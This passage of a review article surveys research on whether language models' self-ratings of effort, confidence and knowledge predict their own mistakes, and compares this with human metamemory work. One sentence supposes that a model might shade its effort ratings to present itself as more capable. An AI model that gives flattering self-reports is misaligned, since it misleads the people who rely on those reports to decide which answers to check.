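Bhattacharyya and colleagues also analysed each task separately, using whichever of the seven ratings worked best for each model. The AUROC was then roughly 0.62 to 0.70 for most kinds of task. Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because on a small task the best of seven ratings may do well partly by chance. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the best of seven unrelated, meaningless ratings would have an average AUROC of about 0.58.

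A rating with a high pooled AUROC can still help decide which requests to send to a person or a stronger model when users ask about subjects as different as chess and chemistry. It is much less useful for choosing which of 100 similar physics answers to check.

### Reasoning and recall

Which rating worked best depended on the kind of thinking a task required. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had three other language models classify the tasks by majority vote, with moderate agreement among the three. The table gives the AUROC for several kinds of task, with all 12 models' answers combined.

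| Kind of task | Confidence | Effort | Best rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.856 (ability) |
| Conceptual knowledge | 0.642 | 0.698 | 0.698 (effort) |
| Procedures and methods | 0.681 | 0.769 | 0.769 (effort) |
| Fast, automatic thinking | 0.697 | 0.665 | 0.718 (ability) |
| Slow, deliberate thinking | 0.638 | 0.722 | 0.722 (effort) |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.592 | 0.624 | 0.624 (effort) |
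| Causal reasoning | 0.587 | 0.540 | 0.600 (understanding) |

Effort ratings best predicted whether answers were right on most tasks that involved reasoning, while ability and confidence ratings did so on recall. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that recalling a wrong fact needn't take more effort than recalling a right one, as when people think Sydney is Australia's capital.

Across all 17 kinds of task, the average AUROC was 0.664 for confidence, 0.682 for effort and 0.710 for the best rating in each case. Combining the models probably raises the figure for effort a little. Larger models report less effort and tend to get more answers right, so effort ratings can score well by distinguishing strong models from weak ones.

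Recall was also easier to predict overall. In the analysis of single tasks, the best rating had an AUROC of about 0.76 for pure recall. Only three tasks tested pure recall, and two were about the periodic table, so the result may not hold for other kinds of fact.

### Calibration and use of the scale

To measure calibration, Bhattacharyya and colleagues converted each rating into a chance of success. They rescaled each model's ratings to run from 0 to 1 and reversed effort, so that a model's highest effort rating meant certain failure and its lowest meant certain success. Averaging their figures over the 12 models gives the following gaps between implied and actual success, in percentage points. A positive gap means the ratings were too optimistic.

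| Rating | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0 | +13 |
| Ability | +14 | +39 |
| Confidence | +20 | +42 |

The errors in effort ratings averaged zero because they cancelled out, ranging from 19 points too pessimistic for one version of Qwen to 15 points too optimistic for another. On hard tasks, effort ratings were still much less optimistic than confidence ratings, including for the larger models.

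As with any effort rating, the result depends on the conversion. The prompt defined a confidence of 10 as absolute confidence that the answer was correct, but an effort of 10 only as extremely high effort, which doesn't imply that the answer is wrong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues discount the low calibration error of the pleasantness ratings because those ratings stayed near the middle of the scale whether the answer was right or wrong. That objection applies less to the effort ratings, which covered the whole scale and separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other rating in the same analysis.

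The models gave confidence the maximum rating of 10 in 37.3 percent of cases, but gave effort its most optimistic rating, 1, in only 6.0 percent. Ties at 10 limit how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. If right and wrong answers had received tens equally often, about 14 percent of the comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one would have been ties at 10.

Confidence ratings also discriminated better on tasks where they varied more (a correlation of 0.32), but effort ratings showed no such relation (0.04). Effort may therefore have done better than confidence partly because the models spread their effort ratings more widely. Asking for confidence on a finer scale, or averaging the possible digits weighted by their probability, as Martorell and Bianchi did with mood ratings, would show how much of effort's advantage remains.

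### Checks on wording and structure

If the ratings were mostly noise, small changes to the prompt should alter them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues repeated the five-task comparison with four models, replacing the numbers with ten phrases from "not at all" to "completely". They measured agreement with the original ratings by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical. Agreement ranged from 0.72 to 0.95 for the competence ratings and from 0.55 to 0.83 for the affective ones, of which self-esteem was the least consistent. Asking for one rating at a time made little difference, with agreement between 0.75 and 0.97.

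The ratings are therefore fairly reliable, meaning that a model gives similar ones when asked in a different way. But they may still be invalid, because a model that based its effort ratings only on how the question looks would be just as consistent.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together. Most of the larger models had two groups. The first contained confidence, ability, understanding and effort, with effort tending to fall as the other three rose. The second contained pleasantness, goals and self-esteem. Some mid-sized models had a single group, so their ratings of pleasantness, goals and self-esteem largely followed the other ratings. The smallest models also had a single group, but effort no longer moved in the opposite direction, which suggests that these models did not use the scales as intended.

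The two groups match appraisal theory, but they don't show that models appraise tasks as people do. Models learn from human writing, in which people who find a task hard also tend to doubt their answers. A model could reproduce that pattern without monitoring its own work.

### Deciding whether to answer

A rating made before answering would be more useful than one made afterwards, because the model could decline questions it is likely to get wrong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this with six models on the hard tasks. In one condition the models had to answer everything. In another they could abstain, and in the rest they first rated their confidence, effort, ability or all three. The effort question asked how much effort the model would need, which is closer to required effort than the wording in the main experiment. The table shows the percentage of attempted questions that each model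 got right.

| Model | Must answer | May abstain | Rates confidence first | Rates effort first | Rates all three first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Claude | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| Gemini | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 30B | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
| Llama 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

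Rating effort clearly helped Claude more than rating confidence did. For the other models the difference between the two was about a point or less, and Llama did slightly worse after rating effort.

A model can raise this percentage by skipping whole tasks that it is bad at, without knowing which individual questions it would miss. Claude seems to have done this in mathematics. It declined 67 percent of the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam after rating its effort, compared with under 1 percent when it could abstain without giving a rating. It answered only 3.1 percent of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 4.1 percent when it had to answer every question. On a test of factual recall, it declined 61 percent of the questions and its accuracy rose from 22 to 50 percent, so it did pick out many of the questions it would have got wrong. Its accuracy had already reached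 44 percent when it could abstain without giving a rating.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested how well the ratings ranked the questions, regardless of what the model then decided to do. They sorted the questions from most to least promising, calculated the accuracy at each cut-off, and averaged the results to get the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, where higher is better. Effort alone did worse than confidence alone for GPT (0.575 against 0.591), Claude (0.490 against 0.517), DeepSeek (0.569 against 0.574) and Qwen (0.534 against 0.584), but better for Gemini (0.719 against 0.663) and Llama (0.436 against 0.385). So when the models gave their ratings in advance, effort largely lost the advantage it had in the main experiment. Averaging all three ratings beat confidence alone for every model except Claude.

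Gemini's ratings were informative, but it hardly acted on them. It declined fewer than 1 percent of the factual questions, although it got 43 percent of them wrong when it had to answer.

### Controlling for difficulty

Effort ratings could predict mistakes because they reflect how the attempt went, or only because they reflect how hard the question looks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave open whether the models' ratings reflect genuine introspection, but an appendix to their paper contains relevant evidence.

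They asked a stronger model that was not in the study, Claude Opus 4.7, to rate how hard each question would be for a typical language model and, separately, for a typical college graduate. They then measured how much each of the seven ratings added to pseudo-R² when the analysis already included either one of these difficulty ratings or the length of the prompt. The table gives the average results for the standard tasks.

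| Rating | Added beyond prompt length | Added beyond difficulty for a graduate | Added beyond difficulty for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.097 | 0.0201 | 0.0078 |
| Ability | 0.065 | 0.0169 | 0.0075 |
| Confidence | 0.061 | 0.0184 | 0.0098 |
| Understanding | 0.045 | 0.0110 | 0.0050 |
| Pleasantness | 0.016 | 0.0068 | 0.0042 |
| Goals | 0.016 | 0.0067 | 0.0039 |
| Self-esteem | 0.014 | 0.0062 | 0.0048 |

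Effort added a lot beyond prompt length, so the models weren't simply treating long questions as hard. Its contribution fell by 92 percent, from 0.097 to 0.0078, once the analysis included Opus's estimate of how hard the question was for a model. In the earlier illustration, this is like going from two groups with success rates of 68 and 32 percent to two groups with 55 and 45 percent. Confidence, which had added less than effort before, now added slightly more.

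On hard tasks, effort ratings added 0.0088 beyond difficulty for a model, compared with 0.0111 for ability and 0.0108 for confidence. When the analysis included both difficulty ratings, effort was a statistically reliable predictor for only six of the 12 models.

The competence ratings mostly kept some predictive value, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues emphasise, but the size of the drop matters more for deciding what the ratings measure. A different model, given only the question, could supply most of the predictive information in the effort ratings.

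This doesn't prove that the models only judged the question, because this kind of analysis attributes any predictive power two predictors share to the one entered first. A student who notices when her work is going badly will notice it most often on problems that everyone finds hard, so her ratings would also overlap heavily with a teacher's estimate of difficulty. The overlap is compatible with self-monitoring, but it means that the effort ratings' high AUROC is not evidence of self-monitoring.

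The small remainder may come partly from the model's own attempt and partly from difficulty that Opus misjudged, since its ratings were whole numbers from 1 to 10 and no one checked them against how often models actually failed. A better control compares right and wrong attempts at equally difficult questions. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) did this for confidence estimates based on a model's own past record. Holding difficulty constant reduced those estimates' lead over ordinary stated confidence from 0.08 to 0.05.

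### Agreement between models and the effect of size

The 12 models largely agreed about which tasks took the most effort. Models with different strengths might have disagreed if the ratings described each model's own difficulty with the tasks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues ranked the tasks by each model's average effort rating and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. W was 0.83 for effort on the standard tasks and 0.81 on the hard ones. For confidence it was 0.57 and 0.58, and for most other ratings it was lower still.

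For effort, a W of 0.83 among 12 models means that the average correlation between two models' task rankings is about 0.81. For confidence, the average correlation is 0.53. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention the possibility that the models all track a common signal of difficulty, but they favour another explanation, that effort ratings differ more from task to task, which makes the rankings less noisy. The two explanations are compatible, because reducing noise produces close agreement only if the ratings have something in common. The same tasks may really be difficult for all the models, and a ranking of whole tasks can't show whether their ratings also agree on individual questions.

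Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, which is the strongest evidence Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer for self-monitoring. The correlation between model size and reported effort was −0.45 on standard tasks and −0.25 on hard ones. They argue that if effort ratings depended only on the question, they would not fall as models become more capable.

That argument rules out the simplest version of the question-reading account, in which every model gives the same rating to the same question. But a model could still judge the question's difficulty and then adjust its rating by a fixed amount, perhaps because it has learned to present itself as capable. This would lower all of that model's ratings equally, so it wouldn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

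Other ratings were just as closely related to model size, with correlations on standard tasks of 0.46 for ability, 0.52 for understanding and −0.54 for self-esteem. Self-esteem had the strongest relation to size, although it was one of the worst predictors of correctness and the least consistent when the wording changed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn against reading much into that result because models of different sizes may interpret the question differently. Models could also differ in how they interpret the question about effort.

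The results suggest that effort ratings are mostly estimates of how difficult a question is, with perhaps a small contribution from how the particular attempt went. The ratings can be useful predictors either way.

### Pleasantness, goals and self-esteem

The affective ratings predicted correctness much less well. In the larger models, even the best of them had an AUROC below 0.65 in every subject area. They did better in some smaller models, but mostly in those where factor analysis didn't separate affective ratings from competence ratings. In small models, pleasantness ratings may measure much the same thing as ability ratings.

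Controlling for difficulty narrowed the gap between competence and affective ratings. On standard tasks, effort added about six times as much as pleasantness beyond prompt length, but less than twice as much beyond the task's difficulty for a model. On hard tasks, the rating of help towards goals added 0.0076 beyond the task's difficulty for a graduate, slightly more than effort's 0.0069. These amounts are too small to make affective ratings useful by themselves, but they suggest that competence ratings stood out mainly because they followed difficulty more closely.

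The questions may account for part of the weakness. Bhattacharyya and colleagues didn't define self-esteem or goals for the models because they wanted to see the default responses. Neither term has an obvious meaning for a program answering a chess problem, and a model could interpret "goals" as the user's, its own or those of its training. Martorell and Bianchi found a related problem with mood ratings. A model's rating of one affective state wasn't specific to that state, and it depended little on whether the question was about the model itself, an assistant described in the third person, or the user.

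### People and newer models

Models seem to differ from people in that their effort ratings predict correctness better than their confidence does. In the experiments by Hoch and co-workers, people's confidence was the better predictor. But those experiments scored each person on one kind of problem at a time, while the main figures for models pool many kinds. If people's results were pooled too, effort might look like a better predictor for them as well, because they might rate it very differently for an anagram and a chess problem. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested no people and list this as a limitation. *CogBattery* (2026) did compare models with people and found that most models' confidence reports separated right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did, but this finding covers only confidence.

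No one appears to have published a direct replication of the seven ratings on newer models by early December 2026. The closest study of newer models is *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (Bai, Ding and Taylor, 2026), which put GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 through 120 simulated healthcare jobs in which problems piled up, and asked them to rate their workload and mood on standard questionnaires. Average workload rose from 29 to 66 out of 100 between the light and heavy stages, and negative mood rose from 1.0 out of 5 before the problems began to 2.6 at the heavy stage. These increases fit the situation, but the study did not test whether the ratings predicted mistakes. The models could also have based their ratings on the prompts, which described each new setback.

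In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage that left the correct answer unchanged. This is a sharper test of difficulty ratings because comparing two versions of the same problem removes most of what makes one problem harder than another. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from about 59 percent, yet on average the models rated the problems that contained it as easier. The accuracy loss was also largest on problems the models rated as easy, where a user relying on the ratings would be least likely to check.

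## Does the rating describe the model or the question?

Controlling for question difficulty suggests that when a language model rates its effort, it may be rating the question rather than its own attempt. It might rate a chess puzzle 8 out of 10 for effort because chess puzzles are usually hard for models, and give the same rating whether it found the checkmate or missed it.

The rating may instead depend on privileged access, meaning information about the model that an outside observer who saw the same question and answer would not have.

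### What privileged access would require

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test. They define a model as having privileged access to a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same query, does not. Supplying the training data is impractical, so they instead trained the second model on many examples of the first one's behaviour. For correctness, the test is whether a model predicts its own right and wrong answers better than another model predicts them.

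One comparison isn't enough, because the second model may simply be a better judge of everyone's answers. Each model therefore has to predict both itself and the other. If A(1→2) is the accuracy or AUROC of model 1's predictions about model 2, the average advantage of self-prediction is:

self-advantage = [A(1→1) + A(2→2) − A(1→2) − A(2→1)] / 2

A general difference in skill between the two models cancels out.

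A positive result can still mislead, because a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Someone might predict a twin's exam mistakes well by noticing which questions they find hard themselves. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore require a model to predict its own behavior better than a near copy of it can.

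*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows how easily information in the question can look like self-knowledge. In an earlier experiment by Ji-An and co-workers, a model learned from examples to predict labels computed from its own internal states. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input text's initial representation predicted some of these labels just as well. They also argue that privileged access isn't sufficient for introspection, because a program could correctly print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity crossed a threshold, without representing its own states as such. That stricter standard matters for theories of introspection, but privileged access would be enough when the question is only whether a rating adds information about correctness.

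### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder and colleagues trained models to answer questions about what they would do, such as "What would be the second character of your response?" On tasks left out of the training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 percent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 percent of the time. On average, the models were about 15 percentage points more accurate about themselves than the other model was about them. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (35.4 against 21.7 percent), although the further training included no questions about the model itself.

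The advantage did not hold on every task. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in to a user's hints or doubts (74.5 against 76.5 percent), and models failed to predict features of long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out internally what it would say and then report the property it was asked about. That would help it predict the second character of its answer, but knowing what it would say doesn't tell it whether the answer is true.

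Song and colleagues replied with a test of 21 open models that had received no special training. They asked each model which of two similar sentences was better English, then compared its answers with the probabilities it gave the sentences. If a model used its own probabilities to answer, its answers should have matched those probabilities better than the probabilities of a near copy, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own no better than a near copy's. Even within one model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded .25 on the grammar task.

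The two results are compatible, since Binder and colleagues also found poor self-prediction before training. But they compared very different models, so some of their 15-point advantage could arise because each model is more similar to itself than to the others. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The same objection applies, because the other models all came from different families. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers the middle position that models do predict themselves better, because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show they are aware of their own processing.

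### Predicting one's own mistakes

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Anthropic researchers trained models to estimate the probability that they knew an answer. The models did this well and partly generalised to new tasks. Binder and colleagues describe the paper's comparison between models as mixed but generally favourable to self-prediction. Later results are less favourable.

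Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. One version of the predictor saw only the question, and the other also saw the answer. The table gives the AUROC.

| Predictor | Qwen's success, question only | Llama's success, question only | Qwen's success, with answer | Llama's success, with answer |
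|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

The self-advantage is about 0.01 when the predictor sees only the question and −0.02 when it also sees the answer. Qwen was much better than Llama at judging Llama's answers, probably because Qwen knew more of the correct answers. Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without training them for the task. The average AUROC was 0.69 both for models predicting themselves and for models predicting one another. Qwen3 8B predicted the success of each of the other four models better than that model predicted its own.

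These tests may miss some self-monitoring. A model that has seen only the question has not attempted an answer, so it has nothing to monitor. In the tests that included an answer, the model read it as quoted text in a new prompt, whereas Bhattacharyya and colleagues had models rate their effort directly after answering.

Models also tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right, with 60 that both get right and 20 that both get wrong. The second model's results alone would predict the first model's success with an AUROC of 0.76. The second model could therefore match the first model's self-predictions by relying on its own chances of success, even if both models had privileged access.

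To get around this, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They used simple classifiers rather than ratings, and trained them to predict a model's success on a question from its own internal state after reading it, or from another model's. Across all questions, the model's own state did not consistently give better predictions. Where the models disagreed, it gave slightly better predictions on factual questions but not in mathematics. When the comparison included a larger model, Qwen3 32B, the factual advantage was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC in 11 of 12 cases, and zero in the other.

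Even these small figures may overstate the private information, because the outside classifier is at a disadvantage on questions where the two models disagree. On those questions, any sign in the second model's state that it will succeed points to the wrong conclusion about the first. Still, there seems to be some model-specific information about factual recall. This is plausible because two models may have learned different facts but struggle with the same long calculation. It also fits the finding that effort ratings worked best on reasoning tasks, where the question itself may reveal most about the chance of success.

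### Difficulty for students

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to estimate the difficulty of questions from a medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the SAT, an American college admission test. They also had the models answer the questions and checked whether each model's estimates predicted its own mistakes. The average AUROC was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, and most models were near 0.55. GPT-5 did best, at 0.67.

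Li and colleagues call this "metacognitive blindness", but their prompts asked how difficult each question would be for students, rather than for the models themselves, and showed the correct answer. A model could have estimated difficulty for students perfectly and still failed to predict its own mistakes, because models and students struggle with different questions. More than 90 percent of the models solved 70 percent of the medical questions that students found hardest. Across the four sets of questions, the correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was only 0.13 to 0.39.

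In the study, the models' difficulty estimates had an average correlation of only 0.28 with students' results, and the models agreed more closely with one another than with those results. They seem to share a notion of difficulty that doesn't come from observing how students perform, so agreement between models is poor evidence that their ratings are accurate.

### One scale for nineteen models

The data-labelling company Pareto AI asked for something closer to a self-rating in *LLM Metacognition*, its own study of 19 leading models. It published the study on its website in May 2026, apparently without a paper version. The company gave the models questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, without the passages that contained the answers, so they had to rely on memory. Before answering, each model had to say yes or no to whether it thought it could answer correctly.

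The researchers then looked for common patterns in the predictions. Their analysis treats each yes or no as the result of an underlying score passing a threshold:

The model says yes if λ × e + noise > t

Here, e is how easy the question seems on a scale common to all the models, λ is how closely a particular model follows that scale, and t is how cautious the model is. One such shared factor explained 55 percent of the variance in the predictions. A second explained 30 percent, but the researchers attribute it to models that nearly always answered yes or nearly always answered no. Shuffling the questions destroyed any real agreement, yet a similar factor still appeared.

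Models with higher average accuracy were also not reliably more confident on average (slope 0.097, p = 0.5). Pareto AI concludes that the models use the same rough guide to difficulty and differ mainly in the level of difficulty at which they stop saying yes.

The shared factor by itself doesn't prove this. If the same questions are hard for all 19 models, accurate self-knowledge would also produce a large shared factor. Pareto AI did not report how much of the variation in the models' actual success was shared, which we would need to know to separate the two explanations. The lack of a relation between confidence and accuracy is better evidence that the models don't know their overall ability, though with only 19 models the study could have missed a moderate relation. That result is also little evidence about discrimination, because a model that says yes too often can still rank its answers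 well.

In a further experiment, the researchers adjusted the internal state of another model, Mistral 7B, along a single direction. By varying the size of the adjustment, they reproduced each of the 19 models' predictions with roughly 80 percent agreement. This supports the idea that the models share a scale but have different thresholds, though the agreement should be compared with a baseline. If a model answers yes to 80 percent of questions, a program that always answers yes will agree with it 80 percent of the time.

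### Acting on uncertainty

A model may have information about its chances that it doesn't express when asked. Christopher Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this with two games adapted from research on animals, which can't give verbal ratings. (He is not the psychologist whose work on cue integration appeared earlier.)

In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. The aim is to maximize the team's number of correct answers, so the model should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions. He measured how well a model's earlier success on a question predicted its decision to answer that question in the game, after controlling for features such as topic, question length and, for some models, an estimate of how many college-educated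 people would know the answer.

Many models tended to keep the questions they could answer, but the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Signs of difficulty in the question often influenced decisions at least as much, and models sometimes used them wrongly. For example, several models passed more of the factual questions that needed a number to their teammate, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than either member would have alone, and only on two of the four sets.

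The remaining correlation is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. Ackerman controlled for how hard the questions would be for people, but which questions are hard differs considerably between people and models. A model could have produced the same result by recognising the questions that language models usually get wrong. Checking whether one model's decisions predicted another model's success would help rule this out.

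In the Second Chance Game, the model is told that its earlier answer was wrong and has to choose a different one, without seeing what it chose before. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said. Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the earlier answer had supposedly been lost in transmission. Three OpenAI models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, and none of the simpler strategies he considered could explain the pattern. But even the best models changed their answers at most half as often as they should have. Like the tests by Binder and colleagues, this game measures whether models can predict their own answers, which is different from whether they can tell if those answers are correct.

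### Training models to know what they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to improve a model's self-knowledge directly. They made many slightly altered copies of the model and asked each copy trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answers. They then shifted the original model towards the copies that did best at both answering correctly and saying whether they knew the answer, and repeated the process.

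They scored the results with a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model says it knows the answer when it gets the question right, and the false-alarm rate is how often it says so when it gets the question wrong. The function z converts each rate to a position on a normal curve, and d′ is the hit rate's position minus the false-alarm rate's. A model with a hit rate of 69 percent and a false-alarm rate of 31 percent has a d′ of about 1, while a model that says it knows the answer equally often whether it is right or wrong has a d′ of 0.

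The measure d′ does not reward a model for saying yes to everything. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7 percent of the questions correctly, so if it had always said yes, its claims about what it knew would have matched its results 92.7 percent of the time. Its actual claims matched 90.7 percent of the time, and its d′ was only 0.68.

Training raised d′ from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02 in five small open models, and AUROC reached about 0.75 in the three Qwen models. The models became better at judging which questions they could answer, but they could have done so by learning which kinds of trivia are hard.

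To address that possibility, Park and colleagues first taught a small model facts about invented events, using half of a set of questions and answers. They then trained it to judge its own knowledge on ordinary trivia. On the questions about invented events, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. General knowledge of what models find difficult can't easily explain this, since no model could have known the facts beforehand. But the small model had trained on the questions as well as the answers, so it may have recognised the questions without assessing whether it could recall the answers. That familiarity could still count as privileged access, since a model without the same training would lack it. A direct test would be to have a second model predict the first one's success on the same invented facts.

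### Confidence and consensus in people

People also tend to feel more confident when they choose the popular answer, even if it is wrong. Koriat named this the consensuality principle in 2008.

Koriat's 2012 self-consistency model explains how this can happen without anyone knowing what others think. People draw a few considerations from a largely shared pool, choose the answer that most of these considerations favour, and feel surer the more the considerations agree. Suppose 70 percent of the considerations in the pool favour Sydney as Australia's capital, 30 percent favour Canberra, and each person draws three at random. About 78 percent of people will choose Sydney. All three considerations will agree for 44 percent of them, but for only 12.5 percent of the people who choose Canberra. The Sydney group will therefore feel surer on average, although they are wrong.

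A model's reliance on shared difficulty doesn't by itself make it unlike people. The people in Koriat's studies had no direct access to the truth either, and their confidence was informative to the extent that the pool of considerations they shared was.

In Koriat's experiments, however, confidence depended on which answer a person chose, so two people's confidence on the same question could differ in a way that reflected their own thinking. A rating based only on the question's difficulty can't reflect that difference. People also learn from making an attempt. In Fazlija's linear algebra test, students' ratings became better predictors after they had tried the problems. The corresponding test for models is to compare their ratings across attempts at the same question.

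### What a self-rating can add

If a rating mostly reflects difficulty that models share, another model can supply it. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on records of which questions eight models, including itself, had answered correctly. It then predicted its own success better (AUROC 0.867) than when it had trained only on its own record (0.835). In a related test, predictors saw only the question and the chosen option, and removing the name of the model that had answered lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

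A self-rating may still be the easiest option, because it needs no second model and no record of past results. But asking several models for their ratings will help less than it seems if they all rely on the same signs of difficulty. In the earlier example, two models each get 30 of 100 questions wrong, and 20 of those questions are the same for both. A rating that perfectly tracked the second model's failures would flag 20 of the first model's mistakes, miss the other 10, and wrongly flag 10 questions that the first model answered correctly.

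## Feelings of knowing and the decision to try again

A rating that flags likely mistakes is useful only if it changes what happens next, for example by prompting another attempt. People's metacognitive feelings often have this effect. Someone who can't recall an actor's name will usually search longer if the name feels close than if nothing comes to mind. Language models can produce informative ratings too, but it is less clear when they act on them.

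### Predicting what one will recognise

The feeling of knowing is puzzling because people claim to know an answer they can't produce. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether such claims are accurate in two experiments, with 22 and 16 people. The procedure had three steps:

1. People tried to recall the answers to general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system.
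2. For each question they failed, they predicted whether they would recognise the answer.
3. They took a multiple-choice test on those questions, choosing for example between Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter.

People predicted their successes and failures fairly accurately in both experiments. Later studies have usually found that the feeling predicts better than chance but far from perfectly. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, tested 32 students on questions they had failed. The students picked the right answer from four options 49 percent of the time, and their feelings of knowing had a gamma correlation of .29 with picking it. When they recognised one answer but not another, the feeling was stronger for the recognised one about 65 percent of the time, leaving ties aside. The test probably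 understates the accuracy of these feelings, because students who don't know the answer can still guess it or rule out the other options.

Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) asked whether students' feelings of knowing reflect information that other people lack. A student's feelings predicted their later performance better than other people's feelings about the same questions did, but worse than the share of other people who could recall each answer. So people do have some private information about their own memories, but an observer who knows only how hard each question is can predict their performance better. Similarly, language models' ratings add little to a good measure of difficulty.

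### Familiar questions and partial answers

The memory monitor that Hart proposed would save people from searching for things they never learned. In *How Do We Know That We Know?*, Koriat (1993) compares it to checking a computer's list of file names without opening the files. Two other accounts explain the feeling of knowing without a monitor.

According to the cue-familiarity account, which Lynne Reder proposed in 1987, the feeling of knowing depends on how familiar the question seems. Someone who reads a lot about astronomy may feel that they know the answer to a question about Jupiter's moons before any answer comes to mind.

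According to Koriat's accessibility account, people judge whether they know an answer by how much comes to mind, and how easily, when they start searching their memory for it. They might think of a first letter or a related fact. They often can't tell whether these fragments are correct, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling of knowing too. The feeling is therefore accurate only to the extent that the fragments are.

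Koriat (1995) tested this account in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, sorting general-knowledge questions by how readily they bring answers to mind and how often those answers are right. The more readily a question brought answers to mind, the stronger people's feeling of knowing was, whether or not they later recognised the correct answer.

The two accounts are compatible. In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) varied both cues independently and found that each strengthened the feeling of knowing. They argue that familiarity acts first, and that if a question seems familiar enough, people search their memory and whatever they find also affects the feeling.

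Koriat also criticises the standard procedure. Suppose an experimenter asks for the name of the tiny principality between France and Spain. A person who says "Andorra" moves on to the next question, but a person who says "Liechtenstein" has to rate their feeling of knowing. The two may have felt equally sure, and the second person can take the request for a rating as a hint that their answer was wrong.

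### The loop of monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, describe how such feelings could guide behaviour. They distinguish an object level, where a person does the task, from a meta level, where the person keeps a simplified model of how the task is going. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta level. In control, it flows the other way and can start, continue or stop an action. Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, gives the example of a student who reads and memorises material for an exam while checking how well this is going and adjusting the work.

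When someone searches their memory for an answer, the loop works as follows:

1. The person has a quick feeling of knowing and starts searching if it is strong enough.
2. If no answer turns up, the person keeps searching while the feeling remains strong enough and the answer seems worth the time.
3. If an answer turns up, the person judges how likely it is to be right, and then either gives it or searches for a better one.

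A strong feeling of knowing therefore prolongs a search, while strong confidence in an answer ends it.

Nelson, Gerler and Narens found that students who gave no answer had searched longer when their feeling of knowing was stronger. But the students rated the feeling after the search, so a longer search could have strengthened the feeling by turning up more fragments. A 1988 experiment by Nelson and Leonesio, described by Nelson and Narens, avoided this problem by having people rate their feelings of knowing first. They then studied the answers for as long as they liked, and tended to spend longer on answers they felt they knew.

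Control also depends on accurate monitoring. In another of the 1988 experiments, people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they recalled only 49 percent of the items.

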